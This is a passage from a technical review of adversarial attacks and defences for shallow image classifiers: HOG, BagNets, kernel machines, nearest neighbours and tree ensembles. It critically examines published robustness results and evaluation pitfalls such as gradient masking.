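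McCoyd and Wagner wanted an image that the detector would classify as a face but people wouldn't. Blending a face with a picture of granite didn't work, because the detector stopped finding the face once the blend was more than 16% granite, while people could still see it at up to 58%. They then started with the face and repeatedly picked a random pixel, moved its brightness halfway towards the granite's, and undid the change if the detector no longer found a face. The detector classified all the resulting images as faces, but they didn't stand out as faces to McCoyd and Wagner.

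These images failed to fool the detector when the researchers displayed them on a tablet in front of a webcam. The researchers then measured how the screen and camera blurred the image, added noise and changed the contrast, and simulated these effects during the search. The detector found a face in one of the new images 97% of the time through the webcam.

This is an excessive-invariance error because the label stays the same after people can no longer see the face. To look for an oversensitivity error, the same search could start with an image the classifier gets wrong and move it towards one it gets right, while keeping the wrong label. The method needs only the labels, so HOG and visual-word classifiers have no special protection against it, though it can take many queries.

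### HOG and images crafted on VGG16

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) used transfer attacks to test whether HOG filters out perturbations made for a deep network. Earlier work had attacked HOG classifiers directly.

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and enlarged each image from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels. They crafted FGSM and PGD perturbations on VGG16, a deep network they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. They then converted the clean and altered images to greyscale, computed the HOG features, and gave them to classifiers trained only on clean images. The classifiers were nearest neighbours with k = 3, a decision tree, a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and a small neural network with two hidden layers.

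The eight configurations start from a baseline, C1, and change one setting at a time.

| Configuration | Cell width in pixels | Edge directions | Cells normalised together | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4/255 |
| C2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4/255 |
| C3 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4/255 |
| C4 | 8 | 6 | 2 × 2 | 4/255 |
| C5 | 8 | 6 | 3 × 3 | 4/255 |
| C6 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4/255 |
| C7 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4/255 |
| C8 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 8/255 |

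Every classifier lost accuracy in every configuration. At ε = 4/255, the four classical models lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their clean accuracy under FGSM. FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD did in all 32 combinations of classical model and configuration. Hsain and colleagues concluded that HOG provides no inherent defence and that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

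### How much of the loss was memorisation?

Hsain and colleagues trained their final models on the full training set and then attacked those same images. They considered this acceptable because they were interested in relative losses. But a model can label a training image correctly because it has memorised it, and then even a harmless change to the image may cause an error. Their cross-validation results for C1, which estimate accuracy on new images, show that this problem is serious.

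| Classifier in C1 | New clean images | Clean training images | Training images after FGSM | Training images after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

Nearest neighbours was more accurate on attacked training images than on new clean ones. A clean training image is its own nearest neighbour, so with k = 3 it starts with one correct vote out of three. Altering the image can remove that advantage without exploiting any weakness that would affect a new photograph. The kernel SVM's accuracy on training images fell from 74.3% to 31.0% under attack, but its accuracy on new clean images was only 33.4%. Much of the drop for both classifiers may therefore come from losing the benefit of having memorised the training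 images.

The linear SVM is better evidence because its accuracy was nearly the same on new images and training images. FGSM lowered its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4%, a relative loss of 35%, and PGD lowered it to 32.5%. HOG therefore didn't remove all of the perturbation's effect.

But some of that effect may be ordinary noise damage. Hsain and colleagues didn't test random changes of the same size, so we can't tell whether the HOG classifiers responded to the pattern crafted on VGG16 or just to the extra faint edges. They suggest that FGSM beat PGD because PGD fits its changes too closely to VGG16, while FGSM damages the simple edges that HOG records. Without a test of random changes, it's also possible that FGSM simply adds more noise overall, since it moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while PGD can change some pixels less. FGSM also transferred better than PGD against AlexNet, an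 older deep network, so its advantage wasn't specific to HOG.

The study uses AlexNet as its reference for transfer between deep networks. FGSM lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 90% to 77%, a relative loss of 14%. Hsain and colleagues compare this with losses of 17% to 31% for three HOG-based models in C5, their best configuration. AlexNet's test accuracy was 84%, so it had memorised much less than the nearest-neighbour and kernel models appear to have done. In percentage points, AlexNet lost 13, close to the linear SVM's 14.6 in C1. Neither comparison shows how the models would fare under direct attack, because no HOG classifier in the study faced an attack computed on its own features. VGG16, which was attacked directly, fell from 98% to about 18% under FGSM and about 1% under PGD.

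Differences of several points between configurations may be chance, because Hsain and colleagues didn't repeat their runs. The small neural network's clean accuracy was 48.5% in C1 and 42.0% in C8, although the HOG settings and clean images were identical. They also report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and altered images at ε = 8/255. For ordinary images with pixels between 0 and 1, a change that small should give a similarity above 0.99, so either the similarity wasn't computed on the pixels themselves or the changes were larger than stated.

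The linear SVM's results suggest that coarser features filter out part of the attack. With cells 6, 8 and 10 pixels wide, it lost 41%, 35% and 25% of its accuracy under FGSM. Recording three edge directions instead of six also reduced the loss to 25%, but clean accuracy fell to 30.2%. Normalising cells in three-by-three groups was more useful, since it raised clean accuracy to 49.7% and cut the loss to 27%. Hsain and colleagues think larger groups smooth out the perturbation. Larger groups would also keep a nearly flat cell from being scaled up to the same strength as a cell with real edges.

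### Bags of patches scored by a deep network

Brendel and Bethge designed BagNets, a family of models that keep the bag but replace the hand-designed descriptor with a deep network. They started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. As a result, each feature in the top layer depends on a square patch, called its receptive field, that is only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice as wide as the usual 224-pixel image.

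A BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 features, and a linear classifier converts these into a score for each class. The model then averages the scores over all N patches:

score for a class = (1/N) Σᵢ (score of patch i for that class).

A BagNet doesn't round image patches to visual words. It scores them with a deep network, so it isn't a shallow classifier, but it combines those scores as simply as a spam filter combines word scores.

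With 33-pixel patches, the model's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, this fell to 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The best earlier visual-word models had reached 75%. Much of their disadvantage therefore came from describing the patches poorly rather than from ignoring where the patches were.

As with any linear classifier on a bag of features, the effects of separate changes add up if the altered areas are too far apart to share a patch. Brendel and Bethge value this property because it shows exactly how much each part of a photograph contributed to the decision. An attacker can use the same information to choose which areas to alter.

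### How one sticker can outweigh the rest of an image

In a patch attack, the budget limits the attacker to one small area, but they can change the pixels there as much as they like, for instance by putting a printed sticker on an object. People can see the sticker but still recognise the object.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and the network misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. To find out why, they looked at the class each local feature would predict on its own. The attack raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% on clean photographs to 84.4%. Because ResNet-50 has large receptive fields, a small patch can affect features across most of the image.

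The stickers also produced extremely high local scores for the wrong class, and a single extreme value can shift an average a long way. If 99 patches each give the correct class a lead of 2 and the last patch gives a wrong class a lead of 300, the wrong class wins. A small receptive field limits how many scores a sticker can change but not how extreme they can become, so a BagNet that takes a plain average is still open to attack.

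### Capping or discarding patch scores

Capping word counts would have stopped the single-word attack on POPFile, and capping patch scores has a similar effect in a BagNet. Zhang, Yuan, McCoyd and Wagner introduced this defence in 2020 as Clipped BagNet.

Suppose a BagNet scores a 17-pixel patch every 8 pixels across a 224-pixel image, which gives 26 by 26, or 676, patches. A square sticker covering 3% of the image is about 39 pixels wide and can touch at most 7 by 7, or 49, of them. If the defence limits every score to between 0 and 10, the sticker can lower the correct class's score by at most 10 in each of these patches and raise a rival's by at most 10. The difference between their average scores can therefore change by at most 49 × 20 / 676, or 1.45. If the correct class's average score on the clean image is more than 1.45 above every rival's, no sticker of this size can change the label,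 whatever its position or pattern.

With 33-pixel patches, the same sticker could touch 81 of 576 patches and change the difference by up to 2.8. Larger patches therefore make a BagNet more accurate on clean images but weaken the guarantee. One can also calculate a tighter limit for a particular image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) applies these ideas to object detection. It explains that you can find the lowest possible score for a class by setting every patch score under the sticker to zero and adding up the rest.

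Xiang and colleagues' PatchGuard discards suspicious scores instead of only limiting them. It looks for an area with abnormally strong evidence for one class, masks it, and classifies the image from the remaining patches. To avoid the risk of masking, an attacker has to keep the scores moderate, and moderate scores may not change the average enough to change the label. Xiang and colleagues used this to prove, for individual images, that no sticker within the size limit could change the label. Masking sometimes removes genuine evidence, but they found that losing a few patches seldom changes the label of a clean image.

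These guarantees depend on the attacker changing only one small area. *DetectorGuard* notes that PatchGuard's masking has limited robustness to several stickers at once. An attacker who changes every pixel by up to 8/255 can affect all 676 patches, so the calculation above guarantees nothing against that attack.

Such a guarantee also no longer requires small receptive fields. PatchCleanser, published by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal in 2022, works with any image classifier. It covers different parts of the image itself and checks whether the predictions agree. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) is about how to train classifiers for defences that come with a proof.

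### Visual words as an alarm

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, also used visual words to detect attacks on deep networks. They added a layer that compares a network's local features with a set of learned visual words, each linked to a typical picture of one class. If an attack makes a photograph of a cat activate a visual word for "dog", the linked picture will show a dog. A second network checks whether the input and the linked picture seem to show the same class.

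On CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of at least 96% against four attacks aimed directly at the visual-word network. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. But when the attacker knew all the detector's details, a strong attack fooled it every time on handwritten digits and on FashionMNIST. Training the detector on such attacks reduced their success rate to 8% on the digits and 27.2% on FashionMNIST.

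Nakka and Salzmann also reported that the visual-word layer made the classifier harder to fool, but this was probably gradient masking. On handwritten digits, a repeated gradient attack on the visual-word network succeeded 24% of the time, while the same attack computed on the original network and then transferred succeeded 100% of the time. An attacker with complete knowledge of the visual-word network should do at least as well, since they could always use the transferred images. The direct attack probably failed so often because the layer assigned nearly all of each feature's weight to the closest visual word, which left almost no gradient to follow.

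## Are kernel, nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers harder to fool than neural networks?

On small greyscale images, several kernel machines keep more of their accuracy under heavy attack than ordinary neural networks, although the largest reported advantage may be partly due to a weak attack. Ordinary tree ensembles seem to be at least as easy to fool as networks. How easily nearest-neighbour classifiers are fooled depends on how many neighbours they use and how far apart the classes are.

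### Four early comparisons

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks, but they also tested linear classifiers. For each MNIST training digit, they searched for the smallest change that made a model mislabel it. They measured the size of a change as the root mean square of the pixel differences, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

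| Classifier | Test error | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weak weight decay (λ = 0.0001) | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Softmax, moderate weight decay (λ = 0.01) | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Softmax, strong weight decay (λ = 1) | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |
| Softmax on features from an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

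With weak weight decay, the linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the two deeper networks. Strong weight decay more than doubled the change an attacker needed, but it also nearly tripled the error rate. Regularisation therefore mattered more here than depth. The search for the smallest change is exact only when the loss is convex, so smaller changes than those in the table may fool the networks.

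A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives each class a centre and scores an input by how close it is to that centre. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.25 made it mislabel 55.4% of MNIST digits, compared with 99.9% for the softmax model and 89.4% for the maxout network. The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits but only 1.2% on the digits it got wrong under attack; its outputs for the ten classes need not add up to 100%. The other two models had at least 79% confidence in their wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that a system could detect the low confidence and refuse to answer.

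"Immune" is too strong a word for a model that was wrong more than half the time. FGSM also isn't the best attack on a curved score, and it isn't designed to raise confidence in the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that RBF units generalise poorly because they respond only to inputs near their centres. When they tried to build deeper models with enough of this behaviour to resist attacks, the models had high error even on their training data.

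Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, concluded that a shallow classifier seemed more robust than a deep one. They compared logistic regression (about 7.5% error) with a convolutional network (0.8% error), using 125 correctly classified MNIST digits for each. They made an adversarial version of every digit, then added random noise to see whether it restored the correct label. A little noise did so more often for logistic regression.

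This doesn't measure how hard it was to get the digits misclassified. The smallest successful change leaves an image just across the boundary. If the boundary is straight, random noise will push the image back about half the time, however far away the original was. The changes were smaller on average for logistic regression, with a mean standard deviation across pixels of 18.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, compared with 23.0 for the convolutional network. With a lot of noise, the noise comparison reversed, and more of the logistic regression's images kept their wrong labels.

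Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. They attacked a small convolutional network, a linear SVM and a logistic regression on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They measured how many of the images each model labelled correctly were still labelled correctly after an attack. The convolutional network did best on all three datasets under every attack, including FGSM, PGD and a search for the smallest Euclidean change.

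### How the choice of measure decides the winner

Szegedy and colleagues' figures show how two reasonable studies could rank the same pair of models differently by choosing different attack budgets. If every digit a model labels correctly needed exactly that model's average change to fool it, no attack would succeed at a budget of 0.05. The network with 200-unit layers would then have a robust accuracy of 98.5%, and the strongly regularised softmax classifier, which is linear, would have 80%. At a budget of 0.10, the network would fall to zero while the softmax classifier stayed at 80%.

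Sun and colleagues counted only the images that a model labels correctly, which removes only part of the effect of clean accuracy. A model that makes many errors probably also has many correctly labelled images close to its decision boundary, which makes it look fragile. But it may look robust instead, if the images it gets right are only the easy ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that unequal accuracy affected their comparison, especially on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the linear models were much less accurate than the network.

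Apart from the RBF network, all four studies also used almost only linear models as their shallow classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues had already shown with SVMs that a kernel can make a shallow classifier more accurate and harder to fool on digits, so kernel machines are a better test of what shallow classifiers can do than linear ones.

### Kernel machines against networks on small images

Yadav and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They trained kernel machines with three loss functions. Kernel ridge regression uses the squared error, kernel logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and a kernel SVM uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a wide enough margin. They trained each with the Gaussian kernel and with the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which has a sharp peak at each training example.

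The neural networks Yadav and colleagues tested were a fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet-5, and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. The main datasets were FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits), which each contain 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images in ten classes. Yadav and colleagues chose each model's settings solely for accuracy on unaltered images. They then attacked the model with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically, and took the lower of the two accuracies. The table shows some of their results under PGD, with the perturbation budget measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

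| Model | Clothing: clean | Clothing: 8/255 | Clothing: 20/255 | Characters: clean | Characters: 20/255 | Characters: 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| Ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 92.6% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
| Logistic regression, Laplacian | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
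| SVM, Laplacian | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 90.5% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| SVM, Gaussian | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 49.5% | 3.9% |

On the clothing images, the kernel machines have a large advantage over the neural networks, even at a small budget. A budget of 1/255 lowers LeNet's accuracy to 84.0% and WideResNet's to 77.6%, while ridge regression with the Laplacian kernel stays at 88.6%. Low clean accuracy doesn't explain this advantage, because the ridge regression model is as accurate as LeNet on clean images.

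On the characters, the networks are more accurate under weak attacks. WideResNet still labels 95.0% correctly at 8/255, more than any kernel machine in the table does without an attack. Its accuracy then falls steeply, and by 20/255 all the kernel machines are ahead of it. The Gaussian SVM is still behind LeNet at 20/255 and is no better than LeNet at 40/255. "More robust" here therefore means that accuracy declines more slowly as the attack gets stronger. On this dataset, an attacker limited to very faint changes would do less damage to WideResNet than to the kernel machines.

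Gaussian kernel logistic regression, which isn't in the table, kept 73.4% accuracy on the characters at 40/255, while ridge regression with the same kernel kept 12.5%. Yadav and colleagues also tested networks with adversarial training, in which each training step uses images just altered to fool the current network. LeNet kept 28.0% after this training, and the fully connected network kept 20.1%.

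The comparison with those networks is somewhat unfair because they were trained at a budget of 16/255, and networks' accuracy often falls quickly beyond their training budget. Kernel logistic regression, however, was not trained against any attack. Its robustness came with lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models had. On clothing images, its clean accuracy was 87.0%, 3.6 points below LeNet's, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 72.3%.

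### Photographs and tables of data

The kernel machines' advantage is weaker on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes against frogs, instead of all ten classes together. The kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs, by up to 4%. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines in the Euclidean norm and more robust in the ℓ∞ norm. Telling two classes apart is easier than the standard ten-class task, so there is little reason to expect a larger kernel advantage there.

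Kernel machines compare images pixel by pixel, which works poorly for photographs. Recursive feature machines are an attempt to fix this. They start as ordinary kernel machines, then measure which directions in the input affect the score most, stretch the distances along those directions, and train again. They are a borderline case of shallow classifiers because they learn something about the features as well as the decision rule.

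On the house numbers in SVHN, this process raised a Gaussian kernel machine's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%. With perturbations of 2/255, the recursive machine was still more accurate than the original, at 56.6% against 53.9%, but at 8/255 it was less accurate, at 21.3% against 34.4%. With the Laplacian kernel, each further round of feature learning tended to reduce robustness. Part of the kernel machines' robustness may therefore come from the same limitation that makes them inaccurate on photographs.

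Yadav and colleagues also tested three tabular datasets, using an attack that keeps each altered record plausible. They conclude that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks on records of phishing websites and bank marketing calls, but less robust on the Adult census data. The phishing result depends on the kernel machine used. At the smallest attack budget, the recursive kernel machine kept 63.5% accuracy, the fully connected network 42.0% and plain kernel ridge regression 31.1%. On the bank data, plain kernel ridge regression was the most robust, with about 86% accuracy at every budget. But nearly 88% of the customers said no, so a model that almost always predicts "no" would look accurate and robust.

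### How far can the 73.4% be trusted?

Changing only the loss function moves a Gaussian kernel machine from 73.4% to the 16.2% that Yadav and colleagues report for the SVM, which is odd. Elsewhere they report 3.9% for a Gaussian SVM at the same budget under PGD, without explaining the difference. All the models are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples, so they differ only in the weights and the kernel's length scale σ.

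One possible explanation is that the logistic model relies on more of its training examples. An SVM gives zero weight to every example well on the right side of the boundary, so the boundary's shape depends on a limited number of examples that are close to it or on the wrong side. Logistic regression gives every example some weight. Yadav and colleagues trained it in small steps starting from zero, and the first step gives all the examples in a class the same weight. If training stops early, the model is close to a vote among all the examples. Such a model is the kernel version of the untilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin found hard to attack, and early stopping would also explain the lower clean accuracy. The search for settings may also have contributed, because it covered different ranges of σ for the two losses. Comparing the two losses at the same σ and clean accuracy would help separate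 these explanations.

The other possibility is that the attack failed. Both PGD and AutoPGD followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇fₖ(x),

where pₖ is the model's probability for class k, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and fₖ is the score for class k. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, every factor pₖ − yₖ is close to zero. The gradient can then become too small for the computer to represent, and the attack has no direction to follow, even if a wrong label is nearby. An attack that raises the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score avoids this problem because it doesn't convert the scores into probabilities.

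Yadav and colleagues checked their results with the gradient-free attack described earlier, which estimates slopes from pairs of random changes. For Gaussian kernel logistic regression, it did worse than PGD on clothing and digits, as it should if PGD is working properly. They report the same for the characters, the dataset with the 73.4% result, but give no figures there. The check can detect a jagged loss because it averages over many directions, but it can't detect a flat one because, like PGD, it finds no slope there.

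Random-feature models with the Laplacian kernel showed the jagged kind of masking. These models replace the exact kernel with tens of thousands of random waves. On the characters at 20/255, one such model kept 81.1% accuracy under PGD but only 8.6% under the gradient-free attack. Yadav and colleagues attribute the failure to the very high-frequency waves that the Laplacian kernel requires, which make the slope at one point a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Equivalent models with the Gaussian kernel showed no masking and became more robust as the number of waves grew.

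Another warning sign among the exact kernel machines is that the accuracy of Laplacian kernel logistic regression on clothing levels off instead of falling to zero. It is 30.6% at 40/255 and 26.0% at 55/255, where the Laplacian SVM's accuracy is 0.3%. The logistic model may really be that hard to fool on some kinds of clothing, but the curve would look the same if the gradients had become too small for the attack to use.

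Two further attacks would make the 73.4% figure much easier to interpret. One is the full version of AutoAttack, the standard suite that includes AutoPGD, which also contains attacks with a different loss and a random search that needs no gradient. The other is a transfer attack, which would be even simpler. Adversarial examples at 40/255 already exist for the Gaussian SVM on nearly every character, and the logistic model could be tested on them. Until someone runs such tests, 73.4% is best read as an upper limit. The broader finding that kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly than undefended networks on these images doesn't depend on this figure, because it also holds for ridge regression and the Laplacian SVM.

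### Kernel width and earlier results on SVMs

Earlier studies were less favourable to kernel machines. In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Tony Wang (2021) found that kernel classifiers and neural networks "are non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues call this the work closest to theirs. They think the results differ because of tuning, since their Gaussian kernel machines were robust when well tuned. But their Gaussian SVM kept only 8.3% accuracy on clothing images at a perturbation of 20/255, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

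The most important setting is the length scale σ, or kernel width. If σ is much larger than the distances between images, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²). When the positive and negative weights balance, the squared terms in x cancel and the score is linear in x. A very wide kernel therefore gives a linear classifier, which many tiny changes can fool. If σ is small, only the closest training examples matter, and the classifier behaves more like nearest neighbours.

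A narrow kernel can also make a classifier look far more robust without moving its boundary, because the gradient becomes too small for an attacker to follow. For example, if one positive and one negative training example have equal and opposite weights and are a Euclidean distance of 10 apart, the boundary lies halfway between them whatever the kernel width σ. The attacker always has to move the positive example by 5 to reach it. With σ = 5, the slope of the score at the positive example is about 0.05, and a gradient attack can follow it to the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the slope is about 10⁻⁸⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack can't start.

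Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied gradient-descent attacks on Gaussian SVMs. As they narrowed the kernel, the attacks went fairly suddenly from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, and the SVM's accuracy didn't suffer. They could predict which attacks would work without running them. They presented the narrow kernel as protection against gradient-descent attacks, which is a more limited claim than robustness to attacks in general. They also proposed a different way to construct adversarial examples, based on the ratio between gradients.

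Yadav and colleagues also varied the kernel width, σ. With the Laplacian kernel, a smaller σ generally lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under strong attacks. With the Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and depended on the dataset. In a separate experiment, they tested a family of kernels ranging from the pointed Laplacian to the smooth Gaussian, and smoother kernels were less robust on three of the four datasets. All the attacks used PGD, so some of the apparent benefit of narrow and pointed kernels could come from the effect shown in the two-example calculation.

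### Training a kernel machine against attacks

Adversarial training is harder for a kernel machine than for a network, because the usual mathematical guarantee that the best solution is a weighted sum of similarities no longer applies once an attacker can move the training examples. Yadav and colleagues get round this with an approximation. If ε is small, the most an attacker can change the score f at a training example xᵢ is about ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes times the budget. For two classes with labels yᵢ = ±1, they therefore minimise

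Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The first term is the logistic loss, the second penalises steep slopes at the training examples, and the third is the usual regularisation. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere, so the slope penalty for each example is ε‖w‖₁.

For each training example, the best solution now adds a weighted derivative of the kernel to the usual weighted similarity, which lets the program adjust the slope of the score at that example as well as its height. The problem is convex with two classes, so the program can't get stuck in a poor solution, but it isn't convex with ten. Training with ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression. The method needs a smooth kernel, so it works with the Gaussian kernel but not with the Laplacian.

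On the characters, the resulting classifier had an accuracy of 88.4% on clean images and 82.4% at a perturbation of 20/255, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary LeNet at that perturbation. Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation needed to fool each model on each image, and by that measure this classifier was the hardest to fool. The gradient-free attack did worse than PGD on it, which is reassuring. However, penalizing slopes at the training examples can easily create flat spots that stall both kinds of attack, so this model needs the same extra tests as the untrained one.

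### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an attacker no score to follow, but we can calculate a lower limit on how far the attacker has to move an input to change its label. Suppose that k = 1, the closest training example with the correct label is at distance a, and the closest with any other label is at distance b. Moving the input by δ increases the first distance to at most a + δ and reduces the second to at least b − δ. The label can't change as long as a + δ is less than b − δ, so the attacker must move the input by at least (b − a)/2. The classifier is therefore robust when test inputs lie close to training examples of their own class and the classes are far apart.

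*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies nearest-neighbour classifiers as the training set grows without limit. If the number of neighbours, k, is fixed and inputs in some region belong sometimes to one class and sometimes to the other, more data makes the classifier easier to fool there. The training set eventually contains examples of both classes arbitrarily close to any input in the region, so the smallest change that flips the prediction shrinks to zero, even if one label is right 95% of the time.

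A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier can be accurate and still easy to fool. If the best possible classifier has an error rate R, the error rate of 1-nearest-neighbour with two classes approaches 2R(1 − R) as the training set grows, which is 9.5% when R = 5%. A test without attacks would show accuracy of about 90%, but it would not reveal that almost any input in the region where labels are uncertain has an adversarial example next to it. Where the labels are certain, nearest neighbours becomes robust with enough data.

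Letting more neighbours vote averages out the stray labels. Wang and colleagues prove that if k, the number of neighbours, grows at least as fast as √(d·n·log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of training examples, nearest neighbours becomes as robust as the best possible classifier. They don't know whether k has to grow that fast. For two kinds of MNIST digit, with 784 pixels and about 12,000 training images, the formula gives roughly 9,400 neighbours, ignoring constant factors. That is more than all the training images of either digit, so the vote would depend little on the image being classified.

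Wang and colleagues therefore proposed changing the training set and keeping k = 1. Their program picks a radius r and marks an example if it is confident about the label and all the examples within r have that same label. It then keeps all the marked examples and removes as few of the others as possible so that no two examples with different labels are within r of each other. This enforces the separation that the (b − a)/2 argument relies on. In tests on three datasets, the pruned classifier did about as well as or better than both ordinary nearest neighbours and nearest neighbours with adversarial training.

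Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, 2018) compared nearest neighbours with an adversarially trained network on MNIST. At ε = 0.5, perturbations reduced the network's accuracy to 0% but left nearest neighbours at 78%. They argue that nearest neighbours has an advantage because its decision boundaries extend straight out from the region where real images lie, instead of tilting towards it.

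The 78% must measure how well the perturbations transferred to nearest neighbours, rather than accuracy against a direct attack. With ε = 0.5, a direct attack could turn every pixel of any image the same mid-grey, and no classifier can recognise a digit in a blank image. The perturbations must therefore have been poorly suited to nearest neighbours. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack for nearest neighbours, which repeatedly moves the image away from neighbours of the correct class and towards neighbours of other classes. The resulting images began to look like digits of the other class, while the network's adversarial examples did not. This is better evidence for their argument, because a 3 that has been changed until it looks like a 5 is hardly an adversarial example.

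Most of this work is theoretical or uses simple images. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) knew of only four earlier studies that directly examined the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers. One had linked robustness to the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which inputs actually vary.

### Finding the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble

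Trees give an attacker no gradient, but *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) shows how to calculate the minimal perturbation exactly. Each test in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, such as "pixel 300 is below 0.4", so an ensemble divides all possible images into a finite number of boxes and gives every image in a box the same score. The task is to find the closest box with the other label.

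There are far too many boxes to try one by one. Changing a pixel may move the image to a better leaf for the attacker in one tree and a worse leaf in another, so the attacker can't choose each change separately. Kantchelian and colleagues prove the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of m clauses, such as "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. The leaf reached when the clause is false scores −m, and all the other leaves score +1. A single false clause makes the total negative, so an input with a positive total exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding any input with a given label can therefore be hard, even if it doesn't have to be the closest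 one.

For ensembles of moderate size, a mixed-integer linear program usually finds the answer anyway. The program represents each test by a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false, and each leaf by a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. A few kinds of constraint make the solution consistent:

- A pixel below 0.2 is also below 0.4, so tests on the same pixel can't contradict one another.
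- The input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and that leaf must match the results of the tests above it.
- The scores of the chosen leaves must add up to the wrong label.

A solver then finds the solution with the smallest total change, measured in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. No attack can succeed with a smaller change, so *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses the method as the strongest possible white-box attack.

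Kantchelian and colleagues compared boosted trees and random forests with two kinds of logistic regression, a shallow maxout network, a three-layer deep network and a Gaussian SVM. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The tree ensembles were about as accurate as the other models but consistently the easiest to fool. Since trees are extremely nonlinear, this is evidence against the idea that linear behaviour is the main source of adversarial examples.

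### Choosing splits that an attacker can't easily cross

Trees may be so fragile because ordinary training ignores how close the thresholds are to the data. In a scanned digit, a background pixel is near 0 and an inked one is near 1. A threshold of 0.05 separates them as well as a threshold of 0.5, but an attacker can push a background pixel past 0.05 with about a tenth of the change needed to push it past 0.5.

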